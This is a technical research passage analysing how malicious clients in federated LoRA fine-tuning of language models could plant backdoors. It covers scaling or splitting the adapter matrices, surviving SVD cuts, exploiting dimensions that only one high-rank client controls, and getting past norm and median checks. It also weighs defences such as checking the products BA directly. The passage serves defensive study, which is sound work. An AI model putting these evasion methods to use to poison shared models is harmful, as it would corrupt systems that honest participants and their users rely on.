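With A frozen, Horus has nothing to measure, so detection has to rely on B. The loss is limited because attackers can't tamper with A either, and B determines the whole product. FFA-LoRA also suits Safe-FedLLM's classifier, which needs clients to start from the same A. Attackers could no longer fool the classifier by flipping the signs of both matrices, because they could flip only B, which would reverse the update.

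Honest clients' B matrices still vary with their data, so a server that rejects outliers in B could exclude honest clients, just as it could if it compared the products of B and A.

### The missing attack tests

No published experiments appear to test malicious clients against FFA-LoRA, RoLoRA, FedSA-LoRA, SPRA-LoRA or CFLoRA. The papers that introduced these methods evaluated accuracy and efficiency, and the FFA-LoRA paper also evaluated privacy. Dong and colleagues sort eight earlier attacks on LoRA and related fine-tuning by whether the attack assumes averaging of full updates or of separate matrices, but they have no category for a shared frozen matrix.

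Defence papers also leave this case untested. *IndexGuard* (Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris, 2026) tested a detector on five kinds of adapter, none of which freezes A. Its results do show why a limit that holds for only one round offers little protection. With three attackers among ten clients, the attack success rate (ASR) was 17% after the first round, 83% by the fifth and nearly 99% by the ninth, while clean accuracy stayed around 91%. When the three attackers used different triggers, average ASR reached only 33% by round ten.

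The closest experiment on freezing, *Let's Focus* (2024), used image models without LoRA. Clients shared a frozen set of convolutional layers and trained only the rest of the network. Because these layers stayed fixed, the attacker could study them in advance and designed its trigger around them. Freezing didn't prevent the attack. The backdoor worked on about 60% of triggered images in the worst case for the attacker, and on nearly all of them when half the clients were malicious. These rates may not carry over to FFA-LoRA, because convolutional layers pretrained on images preserve much more useful information than a random A with 16 rows.

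Gradient Assembly Poisoning would need only a small change to work against FFA-LoRA. The attacker would build its harmful adapter on the shared A and then manipulate only B. With A fixed, the server would be checking the real update when it checks B, so the attacker could no longer exploit the mismatch between the factors and their product. It could still keep B within the server's limits. Freezing A would even help the gradual build-up that Dong and colleagues describe, which they attribute to updates staying in a fixed low-dimensional space.

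## Whether exact aggregation passes more or less of an attack

FFA-LoRA makes the average exact by fixing A and letting clients train only B. FLoRA, FlexLoRA and FedEx-LoRA let clients train both matrices, and the server does extra work to average the products BA. The papers that introduced these methods tested only honest clients, so predictions about attacks rest on algebra and experiments with related systems.

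### How the three methods work

Under FLoRA, each client starts every round with a new adapter that has random numbers in A and zeros in B. After training, the server multiplies each client's A by that client's weight, then stacks the A matrices on top of one another and places the B matrices side by side. The product of the two combined matrices is the weighted average of the clients' BA products.

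The clients download this stack, add the product of its two matrices to their copies of the model's weights, and start the next round with new adapters. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Communication-Efficient and Accurate Approach for Aggregation in Federated Low-Rank Adaptation* that this download grows with the number of clients. Ten clients with rank 16 produce a stack of rank 160, which in a 4096 by 4096 layer holds 1.3 million numbers, ten times as many as one client uploads. Wang and colleagues ran their experiments for only one to three rounds.

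FlexLoRA's server averages the clients' full products and decomposes the average with singular value decomposition (SVD). A client with rank 16 receives the 16 largest rank-one pieces as its new A and B and continues training them. The server discards the rest, so these matrices reproduce the average exactly only if it has no more than 16 pieces.

FedEx-LoRA's server averages the A and B matrices separately and calculates the leftover, which is the average of the products minus the product of the averages. Each client adds the leftover to its frozen weights and continues training the averaged matrices. Singhal and colleagues note that any other shared pair of matrices would also make the aggregation exact if the frozen weights absorbed the difference. They chose the separate averages because these gave the best accuracy. The leftover's rank can be as high as the number of clients times the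 adapter rank r, so they also offer a version that sends less data by keeping only the leftover's largest components.

### What one malicious client in ten can deliver

Exact aggregation and separate averaging pass on a change to A alone or B alone equally. They differ when the harm depends on changes to both matrices. With ten equally weighted clients, exact aggregation gives the product of those changes a weight of 1/10, while separate averaging gives it 1/100.

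Suppose the honest clients have stopped changing and the attacker wants to add a harmful matrix T to the shared model. Under exact aggregation, the attacker sends an A and a B whose product is 10T, on top of what the honest clients send. T can be any matrix of low enough rank, and the attacker doesn't need to know the other clients' matrices. This is especially simple in FLoRA because every adapter starts from zero.

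Under separate averaging, the attacker can deliver T cleanly in one round only if T fits the current A or the current B, in which case it can leave that matrix alone and multiply its change to the other by ten. If T needs changes to both, the attacker must multiply both by ten to give their product full weight. The shared model then also includes, at full strength, the product of each change with the honest clients' version of the other matrix. These extra products can affect the model's output on ordinary inputs and so make the attack easier to notice.

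Exact aggregation therefore helps a malicious client for the same reason it helps honest ones. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on one instruction dataset, it scored 4.21 out of 10 on a chatbot benchmark with FLoRA and 3.07 with FedIT. If separate averaging distorts honest updates that much, it may also distort a complicated backdoor.

However, exact aggregation stops a client from gaining influence by splitting the same product into different factors. The tenth client gained influence this way in the earlier example, when it sent (10, 0.1) and the other nine sent (0.1, 1).

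In that example FedEx-LoRA gives the exact total of 0.19, as FLoRA and FlexLoRA do, but it doesn't remove the attacker's influence entirely. The averaged pair is (1.09, 0.91), whose product is 0.99, and the server corrects this by adding −0.80 to the frozen weights. Clients still start the next round from the averaged pair. The gradient for a is proportional to b, which is now about 11 times the honest clients' value, so the attacker could make the next round's training unstable without changing the current model's behaviour.

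Nguyen et al.'s near-exact method, FLoRA-NA, falls between the two. The server gives each client one coefficient for B and another for A, chosen to bring the product of the weighted sums of B and A as close as possible to the exact average. If a client multiplies B by ten and divides A by ten, the server can cancel this by adjusting the coefficients. It can't cancel a rotation of the client's factors this way, because a single coefficient can only rescale a matrix. A client with a very large product would also tend to dominate the search for coefficients, because errors in reproducing that product would add the most to the total error.

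An attacker that overstates its number of training examples reduces the difference between exact aggregation and separate averaging. Suppose ten clients have 100 examples each, and one of them is an attacker that claims 900. Its weight rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The product of its changes to the two matrices then has a weight of 0.5 under exact aggregation and 0.25 under separate averaging, so exact aggregation passes twice as much of the product instead of ten times as much.

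No published experiment appears to run the same attack under both kinds of aggregation. The nearest evidence comes from attacks on plain averaging of the adapters. Chen and colleagues found that the BadNets backdoor had an attack success rate (ASR) of 13% with one attacker in ten clients, 15% with two and 73% with three. If the three attackers made identical changes to A and B, separate averaging gave the product of those changes a weight of 0.09. Exact aggregation would give the product a similar weight, 0.1, with only one attacker, but the changes to each matrix alone would have a third of the weight they had with three. Repeating the one-attacker test with an exact method such as FLoRA or FlexLoRA would therefore test whether BadNets depends on changing A and B together. An ASR near 73% would suggest that it does, and one near 13% that it doesn't.

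A single attacker can also do much more damage than these results suggest. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studies a network without a server, in which 16 participants average their neighbours' adapters. One attacker trained its adapter to refuse any request containing a trigger word. The ASR for the worst-affected honest participant hardly rose for 12 rounds and then climbed to as much as 78%. The attacker ignored the adapters it received and kept sending its own, so honest training never diluted its backdoor.

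### Inspecting a stack client by client

A FLoRA stack keeps each client's adapter in its own block. With ten rank 16 clients, the seventh client's block consists of rows 97 to 112 of the large A and columns 97 to 112 of the large B. The server can delete these and multiply the rest by 10/9, which gives the exact average of the other nine. If it kept the block, it can also remove the client's update after the merge by subtracting p_7B_7A_7 from the model's weights. But this doesn't undo what honest clients learned in later rounds from training a model that contained the malicious update.

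A server can also load a single block into the model and test how the model behaves. Biswas and colleagues let each participant do this with its neighbours' adapters. The participant gives the adapter a few worked examples, one of which pairs an arbitrary word with a refusal, and then asks a question containing that word. Backdoored adapters copy the refusal much more readily than clean ones, even though the word is not the attacker's trigger. The participants who received the adapter compare results and reject it if most of them saw refusals on more than 25% of their prompts.

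A second test looks for memorised refusals. The participants collect refusal phrases that the adapter produces unprompted, then measure how much more likely the adapter is to repeat a phrase after being shown it. The increase is small if the adapter has already memorised the phrase. Used alone, the two tests missed 10% and 8% of the malicious updates in the main experiment. Used together, they caught every malicious update in every setting and rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters. The average ASR among the attacker's neighbours fell from 48–63% to at most 2.2%.

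These tests don't require stacking, since a FedIT server also receives complete adapters and could test them before averaging. They also target only backdoors that cause refusals, and the second test needs a trusted adapter for comparison, which a server may not have. In FLoRA, once a backdoor has entered the merged weights, an honest client's new adapter will seem backdoored too when the server loads it into that model. The server would have to test the merged model with and without the adapter and compare the results.

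Wang and colleagues discuss malicious clients that want to copy other clients' adapters out of the stack, not ones that want to poison the model. Their solution is to split all the adapters into rank-one pieces and shuffle them. With ten clients at rank 16, each client would receive 160 pieces in random order. The server can still inspect the uploads because it has them before the shuffle, but clients can no longer inspect each block themselves.

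Robust aggregation rules work badly on the blocks. The coordinate-wise median is meaningful only if a given entry means the same thing for every client. In FLoRA, row 1 of one client's A and row 1 of another's start as unrelated random vectors, so the median of their entries has no meaning. The median can shrink an update even when all clients agree on it. If three clients with one-number matrices send (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (2, 0.5), each pair has a product of 1. The median of the first numbers is 1 and the median of the second is 0.5, so the aggregated update is 0.5 instead of 1.

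The new random A matrices also interfere with detectors that compare adapters. Safe-FedLLM's classifier requires a shared starting adapter, and FedGraph measures each client's change from one. Comparing the products of B and A doesn't solve the problem, at least early in local training, because even honest clients with identical gradients would produce almost unrelated updates, as with separate seeds in SPRA-LoRA. Giving all clients of the same rank the same random A would help here too, and FLoRA would still be exact, because stacking works with any A matrices.

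### What an SVD cut keeps

FlexLoRA discards the smallest pieces of the average, whether they came from honest clients or malicious ones. Suppose all adapters have rank 2, and nine honest clients send the same two pieces, with sizes 1 and 0.4. In the average of all ten clients, these have sizes 0.9 and 0.36. The malicious client leaves them out and sends something else, in directions perpendicular to theirs unless the table says otherwise:

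| Malicious client sends | Size in the average | After the cut to rank 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One piece of size 3 | 0.30 | Discarded |
| One piece of size 5 | 0.50 | Kept, and the honest piece of size 0.36 is lost |
| Two pieces of size 3.5 | 0.35 each | Both discarded |
| One piece of size 1 that links the trigger to the honest clients' main output direction | 0.10 | Kept |

A strong, concentrated attack survives and displaces something the honest clients learned. The two pieces of size 3.5 have nearly the same total length as the single piece of size 5, but each is too small to survive. A weak attack in its own direction also can't build up over time, because the server discards it every round. The same applies to an honest client whose unusual data teach it something the other nine haven't learned.

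The last row shows how an attacker can avoid the cut. Each piece of the average pairs an input direction with an output direction. If the malicious client makes the trigger produce an output that honest clients also train the model to produce, the SVD combines the malicious and honest updates into one piece that responds strongly to ordinary inputs and weakly to the trigger. That piece is the largest, so the server keeps all of it. A sentiment backdoor that makes the model answer "positive" might work this way, since honest clients also train the model to give that answer. An unusual output, such as a fixed advertisement, would more likely need its own piece.

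Honest updates seem to fill most of the rank that remains after the cut. In *FedMomentum*, Yan, Hua and colleagues (2026) combined the products of honest clients and found about r major pieces, although with ten clients the total could in theory have had rank 10r. The number of smaller pieces fell as training continued. A malicious piece in a new direction would therefore usually have to displace an honest one.

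FedMomentum can pass on weak attacks that FlexLoRA discards. Like FlexLoRA, it puts the r largest pieces into the trainable adapter, but it then merges enough of the remaining pieces into the frozen weights to reach a threshold such as 99% of the total squared size. In the first row of the table, the two honest pieces account for only 91%, so the server would also merge the malicious piece, which would reach every client at full size. The server would drop the piece only if its size were below about 1, compared with 3.6 under FlexLoRA.

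The version of FedEx-LoRA in which the server sends only the largest pieces of the leftover could favour the attacker even more. If nine clients agree and the tenth changes both matrices, the whole leftover comes from the tenth. When honest clients also differ, the largest pieces still tend to come from whoever changed both matrices most.

A server might instead try to remove an attack by discarding the largest piece. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, tested this on a poisoned adapter for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. Removing the largest singular component of each B matrix reduced ASR from 60% to zero, but one epoch of further training on five poisoned examples raised it to 100%. A clean model given the same training was still at zero after one epoch and reached 100% after two. The experiment was centralised, but it suggests that such a cut would give little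 protection against an attacker who stays in the federation. In the example above, the cut would also delete most of what the honest clients had learned.

### Backdoors merged into the frozen weights

FLoRA merges every client's product into the base weights, which stay frozen while the next round's adapters train. Later honest training can therefore counter a malicious product only by adding updates that outweigh it.

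The experiments by Luong and Chen suggest that this often fails. They planted backdoors in the weights of three language models by full fine-tuning on 1,500 poisoned examples, with an ASR above 95% in every case. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data. The table gives the ASR that remained when the trigger was a rare word:

| Model | Film reviews: LoRA | Film reviews: full | Product reviews: LoRA | Product reviews: full | Grammar: LoRA | Grammar: full |
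|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 99.7% | 77.6% | 92.6% | 43.2% | 100% | 99.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.7% | 13.8% | 99.9% | 46.1% | 100% | 99.9% |
| LLaMA | 100% | 33.7% | 100% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |

When the trigger was a whole sentence, ASR after LoRA was between 84% and 100%. Full fine-tuning left ASR lower than LoRA did on the reviews, but above 98% on every grammar test, so clean training may not remove a backdoor even when it can change all the weights.

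Multiplying the finished LoRA update by a constant did eventually suppress the backdoor. On LLaMA, ASR stayed near its maximum until the constant was large enough and then fell sharply, but a multiplier of 128 also reduced ordinary accuracy. Luong and Chen therefore designed a variant called RoRA, which works in three ways:

- It randomly drops 10% of the frozen weights during training, so that the adapter has to learn more of the clean task itself.
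- It penalises adapters that line up with the main directions of the frozen weights, where the backdoor may be.
- After training, it enlarges each layer's update until its largest singular value matches that of the frozen weights.

With BERT-large on film reviews, the attack success rate (ASR) was 7.5% with RoRA and 99.7% with ordinary LoRA, at about the same accuracy. RoRA worked less well against a sentence trigger on the grammar task, where ASR was still 75% with RoBERTa-large. It would also be risky in federated training, because it assumes that the new training data are clean, and enlarging the combined update would enlarge any new malicious contribution too.

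Luong and Chen's experiments were centralised and used fairly small models, and the backdoors were at nearly full strength before clean training started. In FLoRA, a malicious client has to plant its backdoor with a weight of 1/10 while nine other clients train honestly. FLoRA also merges new honest updates every round, and over many rounds these could correct the model much more than the single LoRA run that Luong and Chen tested.

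Restarting the adapters may also delay a backdoor. In a test with ten clients and LLaMA2-7B, Yan and colleagues found that FLoRA learned more slowly than their own method. They attribute this to losing the trained adapter after each round. In the EuroSAT experiments, slower learning delayed the backdoor but made it last longer. An attacker who sets its A and B matrices directly would avoid the delay.

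FedEx-LoRA merges only part of an attack into the frozen weights. Suppose nine of ten clients agree and the malicious one changes both matrices. The term ΔB_mΔA_m then has a total weight of 0.1, of which 0.01 stays in the trainable adapter and 0.09 goes into the frozen weights. Changes to one matrix alone stay entirely in the adapter. Later clients can't edit the share in the frozen weights, which separate averaging would have left out.

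Merging also makes periodic resets less useful. They removed a lasting backdoor in the EuroSAT experiments, but resetting a FLoRA adapter does not, because the adapter already restarts every round and the backdoor is in the merged weights. To remove it, the operator would have to go back to an earlier copy of the model.

FlexLoRA leaves the whole shared update trainable, so resets could still work. Without resets, a backdoor might still last, as one did in the trainable rank 2 adapters of the EuroSAT experiments.

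## Who controls the extra dimensions when clients have different ranks

FLoRA and FlexLoRA average the clients' products BA, which are the same size whatever the rank, so a larger adapter doesn't give a client more weight. A server that averages A and B separately needs a rule for dimensions that only some clients have, and several of the proposed rules let one client set those dimensions alone. These rules were designed for accuracy and tested only with honest clients. The claims below about attackers are derived from the rules' formulas, not from attack experiments.

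### Why ranks differ

A higher rank can make an adapter more accurate, but it takes more memory, computation and bandwidth. *Preventing Rank Collapse in Federated Low-Rank Adaptation with Client Heterogeneity* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in centralised training of LLaMA-3.1-8B on mathematics problems, going from rank 8 to rank 256 raised accuracy from 70.3% to 74.1% and increased the size of the update from 13 to 416 megabytes. A phone might manage only the smaller adapter, while a hospital with its own servers could train the larger one. According to *A Survey on Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2025), clients may also choose a rank that suits their data.

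In HetLoRA (Cho et al.), clients choose their own ranks, so a malicious client can choose the highest rank the server accepts. The server can check the size of the matrices it receives, but not whether the client's hardware or data justify that size.

### Zero-padding

Suppose ten equally weighted clients take part, nine with rank 4 and one with rank 16. HetLoRA's server pads the smaller adapters with zeros, so in dimensions 5 to 16 the average B and A are each one tenth of the high-rank client's. That part of the client's product BA therefore enters the shared model at 1/100 of its size, compared with 1/10 if the server averaged the products exactly.

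An attacker can undo this by multiplying both matrices by ten in those dimensions. The other clients have only zeros there, so no cross terms arise and the shared model receives exactly the change the attacker wanted. But the product of the uploaded matrices is 100 times the intended size, which a norm check would easily detect.

Cho and colleagues warn that zero-padding biases the model towards high-rank clients, while later papers criticize it for diluting what those clients have learned. Both are right in a sense, because only one client contributes to dimensions 5 to 16, and its contribution is reduced to a hundredth of its strength.

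### Dimension-wise averaging

Several methods end the dilution by averaging each dimension only over the clients that have it. In dimension d, client k's weight is

p_k / (the sum of p_j over all clients j with rank at least d)

*RBLA* (Chen, Tavallaie and colleagues, 2024) applies these weights to the rows of A and the columns of B, and tests the method on small image classifiers. *FediLoRA* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same weights for a 7-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. *PreLort* (Waseem, Tastan and colleagues, 2026) averages the clients' gradients instead of their matrices, but over the same groups of clients.

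If only one client has a dimension, its weight there is p_k / p_k, or 1. The rank 16 client in the example would be the only one setting dimensions 5 to 16. If it is malicious, it doesn't need to enlarge its update, because averaging doesn't shrink the update in those dimensions, so a norm limit loose enough for honest clients would let the attack through. Just one of these twelve dimensions can be enough for a backdoor in a layer.

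Published experiments include this situation. The ten-client setup in *PreLort* has ranks of 64, 32, 16, 16, 8, 8, 4, 4, 4 and 4, with the data split evenly. If all ten clients take part, the rank 64 client's weight grows as follows:

| Dimensions | Clients that have them | Weight of the rank 64 client |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 10 | 10% |
| 5–8 | 6 | 17% |
| 9–16 | 4 | 25% |
| 17–32 | 2 | 50% |
| 33–64 | 1 | 100% |

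Robust aggregation rules can't help where so few clients contribute. The median of one value is that value, and the median of two is their midpoint, which an attacker can move as far as it likes. Against one attacker, the median needs at least three contributors and Krum's guarantee needs at least five. The median could therefore protect only dimensions 1 to 16 of this adapter, and Krum only dimensions 1 to 8.

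Having more clients doesn't remove the problem if only a few take part in each round. Wu and colleagues used 100 clients, with ranks drawn evenly from 8, 16, 32, 48 and 64, and selected ten per round. About 20 clients would have rank 64, but an attacker with that rank would still be the only rank-64 client in about 13% of the rounds it joined.

FediLoRA's weights also undermine Yang and colleagues' aim of averaging out noise from clients whose data lack some images or text, because a dimension with only one contributor has nothing to average. Each client also finds the layer where its A differs most from the previous shared A, and moves that layer part of the way back. At a similarity of 0.6, 40% of the layer's new A comes from the shared one. An attacker can skip this step, while honest clients may pull their own matrices towards whatever the attacker has put in the shared A.

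*RB-LoRA* (Ha, Oh and Jeon, 2026) calculates the same weights with a different formula. It multiplies a client's share of the data by a rarity factor, which is the total amount of data across all clients divided by the amount held by clients that have the dimension. If the only client that has the dimension holds a tenth of the data, its weight is 1/10 × 10 = 1. Its weight would still be 1 if it held a single example, even though Ha and colleagues criticise earlier methods for favouring high-rank clients with small datasets.

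### Where the malicious change ends up

In RBLA, each client trains only as many dimensions of the shared adapter as its rank allows. A backdoor in dimensions 33 to 64 would therefore be absent from the models of clients with rank 32 or lower, so those clients couldn't notice it during training and their updates wouldn't overwrite it. It would still be in the finished model if the operator used all 64 dimensions.

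A backdoor could spread further under raFLoRA, proposed by Wu and colleagues. The server averages the products of the LoRA matrices instead of the separate matrices, using the dimension-wise weights, and then applies singular value decomposition. This moves a strong malicious component from the highest dimensions to the first ones, so it reaches every client in the next round. If none of the selected clients has a given block of dimensions, the server keeps that block's old values, so a weaker malicious component can remain there until another high-rank client takes part.

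Wu and colleagues designed raFLoRA to stop high-rank contributions from fading under FlexLoRA. They proved, for a simplified model of training, that the share of the update outside the dimensions common to all clients shrinks geometrically. If one client in ten has a dimension and training doesn't change the part of the update in it, that part falls to a tenth of its size each round. The fading would also shrink an attack that was too weak to move into the common dimensions. Preventing this fading raised accuracy by about 2.6 points on the image dataset CIFAR-100, and from 40.2% to 41.7% on mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

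### Weighting clients by the norm of their product

HetLoRA normally weights clients by the norm of their products instead of equally, on the theory that a small product from a high-rank client contains little information. If nine clients have products of norm 1 and the tenth has one of norm 5, the tenth gets a weight of 5/14, or 36%, instead of 10%. If it is also the only client with dimensions 5 to 16, its product in those dimensions is scaled by (5/14)², or 13%, instead of 1%.

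Under norm weighting, an attacker that enlarges its update to survive averaging, as in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, also receives a larger weight. Suppose ten clients share the same A, their updates start with equal norms, and the attacker multiplies its change to B by five. With equal weights, the average would contain 0.5 times the attacker's original change, but with norm weighting it would contain 25/14, or about 1.8 times. To deliver its original change at full size, the attacker would need to multiply it by about 3.5 under norm weighting, compared with 10 under equal weights.

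The advantage is greatest in the first round, when the shared B is zero and the norm measures only what each client has just learned. In later rounds, every client's product also includes the shared adapter. If the shared adapter has a norm of 10 and the clients' changes are perpendicular to it, an attacker whose change is five times as large as an honest client's gets a weight of only 11%.

Norm clipping has the opposite effect. A server that uses both clipping and these weights needs to clip before it calculates the weights. With a limit of 1.5, the client whose product has norm 5 would then contribute a change of size 0.21, compared with 0.15 under equal weights and 0.54 if the server calculated the weights before clipping.

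HetLoRA also has clients remove dimensions that they barely use. A malicious client can skip this step and keep its full rank.

### Copying the high-rank client's dimensions

*Towards Federated Low-Rank Adaptation of Language Models with Rank Heterogeneity* (Byun and Lee, 2024) fills the missing dimensions with copies of the high-rank client's rows and columns instead of zeros. If only one client has high rank, averaging the copies returns its values unchanged, so its weight in those dimensions is again 1.

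They measured the effect with 15 clients training a news classifier. The table gives the accuracy of the high-rank client's model before and after the server combined the adapters:

| Round | Zero-padding, before | Zero-padding, after | Replication, before | Replication, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.3% | 39.0% | 84.3% | 82.1% |
| 2 | 71.6% | 42.9% | 88.8% | 86.2% |
| 3 | 86.6% | 50.5% | 89.5% | 86.1% |

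With replication, the high-rank client's model kept nearly all its accuracy after aggregation. The client was honest and had better data than the others, so this helped the federation. A malicious client in the same position could expect much of its backdoor to survive too.

Replication can also create a false majority. If the server takes the median after copying, all ten values in every extra dimension are identical, because nine are copies of the attacker's. Krum would also underestimate the attacker's distance from the other clients. To avoid this, the server would need to check the adapters before filling them in, but it would then have only one value to examine in each extra dimension.

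In the main experiments, all 100 clients start at rank 5, and after the first round the server raises the ten with the best validation accuracy to rank 20. Each round includes ten clients, only one of them at rank 20, so that client alone sets 15 of the 20 dimensions. Selecting by accuracy would keep out attackers with poor models, but backdoors often leave accuracy on ordinary inputs intact, so a malicious client with good data could earn the higher rank.

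### Favouring clients near a shared reference

FedAbA, Qiao and colleagues' method of rewriting updates using the server's reference directions, doesn't give a lone high-rank client full control of the extra dimensions. The server fills missing dimensions with zeros before averaging, so the client's extra dimensions enter the average at about its ordinary weight of 1/10. The client's consistency score, which measures how well its A matrix fits the reference, then raises or lowers that weight.

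This adjustment could penalise an unusual honest client more than an attacker. Suppose nine of ten clients have a consistency score of 0.8. If the tenth is malicious and changes only B, it scores 1, which raises its weight from 10% to 12%. If the tenth is instead an honest client whose unusual data lead it to a different A, it might score 0.4, and its weight would fall to 5%.

A low score can also result from the mix of ranks. In tests with eight honest clients, Qiao and colleagues found that scores fell as ranks became more varied, and many were below 0.5 when ranks ranged from 4 to 32. The weights would reduce the influence of an attacker that edited A heavily, but they wouldn't distinguish the attacker from an honest client with the same score.

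The rewriting step restricts attackers more than the weights do. After five warm-up rounds, no client can add a new input direction to the shared adapter, so a backdoor must use existing directions, much as it would with a frozen A. But the warm-up rounds use ordinary aggregation, so an attacker that takes part in them can influence which directions the server keeps.

Honest clients lose the same freedom, although the accuracy results suggest that the loss is tolerable. In one test, FedAbA outperformed a competing method even among the lowest-scoring fifth of clients. Removing the consistency weights lowered average accuracy by about half a point on both language-understanding tasks and the MMLU knowledge test. An operator worried about the weights' effect on unusual clients could therefore leave them out without losing much accuracy.

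### Limiting one client's control

No one appears to have published an experiment attacking a federation with mixed ranks. In the Horus experiments, Zhang and colleagues mixed different kinds of neural network but used rank 8 throughout. The closest test used noisy data rather than an attack. Wu and colleagues added noise to the images of the lowest-rank clients, and at the highest noise level raFLoRA reached 86.6% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for FlexLoRA. raFLoRA gives high-rank clients more weight, which naturally helps when the low-rank clients have the bad data. They did not test a bad high-rank client, which would be more dangerous for raFLoRA.

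One defence the formulas suggest is for the server to assign ranks at random among the clients that can support them, and to reject matrices that exceed the assigned rank. If one client in ten is malicious and only one client gets a high rank, the attacker has a 10% chance of getting it. Reassigning ranks each round would keep any client from controlling the extra dimensions for long. Ha and colleagues found that random ranks need not reduce accuracy. RB-LoRA scored 38.8% on MMLU with random ranks and 35.5% when clients with more data had higher ranks. But some honest clients with complex data would get too low a rank, and an attacker could still claim to have powerful hardware to qualify for a high one.

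The server could also require a minimum number of contributors for each dimension. Requiring five, enough for Krum to tolerate one attacker, would cut the shared adapter in the *PreLort* setup from rank 64 to rank 8. The rank 64 client would lose 56 of its dimensions. The nested training in *PreLort* might reduce the harm, because each client also trains its adapter to work at lower ranks, which concentrates the most useful information in the first dimensions. A minimum would also protect the privacy of honest high-rank clients under secure aggregation, since the sum over a dimension with one contributor reveals that client's values.

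High-rank clients could still use the excluded dimensions themselves. In *SDFLoRA* (Shen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), each client has a shared adapter, which the server combines by stacking, and a private one that never leaves the client. If a high-rank client kept its extra dimensions in a private adapter, it would retain what it had learned there and no other client would have to trust it, but the shared model would not benefit.

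A less drastic option is to cap each client's weight, for example at 1/4 in any dimension. If the server fills the other three quarters with zeros, the values in that dimension shrink every round, including what honest clients contributed. If it keeps the previous shared values instead, both honest work and attacks build up more slowly, but a lone client that sends the same malicious values every round would still reach 76% of its target after five rounds. A cap would give the operator time to notice an attack but wouldn't stop a persistent one.

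Reducing high-rank clients' influence lowers accuracy more on some tasks than on others. With the small language model TinyLlama, Waseem and colleagues found that replacing zero-padding with dimension-wise averaging alone raised MMLU accuracy by less than two points. In sorting newsgroup posts, the same change doubled accuracy from 14.7% to 29.5%. Capping HetLoRA's norm weights would probably do less harm, since Byun and Lee found that those weights made zero-padding converge only slightly faster.

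Finally, the server could compare the clients' products, which Dong and colleagues recommend checking in any case. All the products have the same size, so the server can compare a lone high-rank client with everyone else. It doesn't need to average the products to do this, which matters because the evidence on how averaging affects accuracy is mixed. Cho and colleagues found that averaging products and then cutting the rank did much worse than HetLoRA, while Wu and colleagues found FlexLoRA about equal to HetLoRA on one task and better on the others.

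However, honest clients' products also differ when their ranks differ. Suppose a rank 16 client and a rank 4 client have identical data, and the rank 4 client's A is the first four rows of the other's. After the first training step, the cosine similarity between their products is only about 0.5, because the smaller adapter captures about a quarter of the larger update's squared length. With nine rank 4 clients and one rank 16 client, Krum would tend to select a rank 4 client, and the shared model would then lose all the extra dimensions.

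A norm limit on the products would exclude less of the honest clients' work, but the server would need to apply the averaging weights before measuring the norm. Otherwise, under dimension-wise averaging, an attacker that is the only high-rank client could put its whole permitted norm into the extra dimensions, where it counts ten times as much as in dimensions that all ten clients share. Applying the weights first would limit the attacker, but it would also shrink the update of an honest client that had learned a great deal in its extra dimensions.

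## Whether a server can check the combined update

Checking the product BA instead of the factors prevents most of the ways a malicious client can disguise its update. The usual objection, which Dong and colleagues also raise, is that LoRA loses some of its efficiency if the server multiplies B by A, but most of the useful checks don't require that multiplication.

### Measuring a product without forming it

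The squared norm of a product is the sum of its squared entries. The server can calculate it from two small matrices:

‖BA‖² = trace((BᵀB)(AAᵀ))

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and BᵀB and AAᵀ are both r by r. For a 4096 by 4096 layer at rank 16, computing both takes about 2.1 million multiplications. Forming BA takes 268 million, 128 times as many, and produces 16.8 million numbers to store.

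A similar formula gives the inner product of two clients' products, which measures how far they point the same way:

⟨B_iA_i, B_jA_j⟩ = trace((B_iᵀB_j)(A_jA_iᵀ))

The comparison also works for clients with different ranks. For ten clients, the server computes ten norms and compares 45 pairs, which takes about 115 million multiplications per layer. LLaMA-2-7B with adapters on its query and value matrices has 64 such layers, so comparing all ten clients takes about 7.4 billion multiplications, roughly as many as the model needs to process one token of text.

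In FedIT every client's product includes the shared adapter, which can make the products look alike late in training. The server should then compare the changes since the last round. If the shared matrices were B and A, client k's change is

B_kA_k − BA = (B_k − B)A_k + B(A_k − A)

This matrix has rank at most 2r, because the server can write it as the product of two matrices with inner dimension 2r. The same formulas apply, but they take about four times as much computation.

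A server can also use the small matrices to compute the singular values of BA, whose squares are the eigenvalues of (BᵀB)(AAᵀ). *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) uses this method to measure how many directions an adapter actually uses. A server could use it to apply Horus's entropy score to BA instead of A, so that a client could no longer manipulate the score by stretching A and shrinking B. *FraQ* (2026) finds the singular values of the exact average in a similar way, without building the full matrix.

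Some systems do form the full products. According to the GLoRA paper by Chen and colleagues, forming the products that determine HetLoRA's client weights dominates the server's computation. Those weights depend only on the products' norms, so the server could use the trace formula to compute them without forming the products.

### Which robust rules can use these numbers

The squared distance between two updates is the sum of their squared norms minus twice their inner product. This is enough for several rules:

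- Norm clipping needs each client's norm.
- Krum needs the distances between clients, and it then uses one client's adapter unchanged.
- Clustering by cosine similarity, as in FedGraph, needs the inner products and norms.
- The geometric median is a weighted average of the updates. The server can find the weights by repeatedly giving nearer updates more weight, and needs to combine the adapters only once, at the end.

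The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean need the individual entries of each update. Suppose three clients' updates have two entries each: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Their median is (0, 0). Rotating all three by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) and (0, 0). The norms and inner products stay the same, but the median becomes (0, 0.71), so no formula based only on norms and inner products can produce the median. The server would have to compute every client's product, which takes 2.7 billion multiplications per layer for ten clients. The result would also usually have too high a rank to fit in an ordinary adapter.

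Clipping has a smaller version of this problem, because a client's clipped change can have rank 2r and the server may not be able to add it to the shared adapter and stay within rank r. Stacking can accommodate the higher rank, and the problem doesn't arise when A is frozen.

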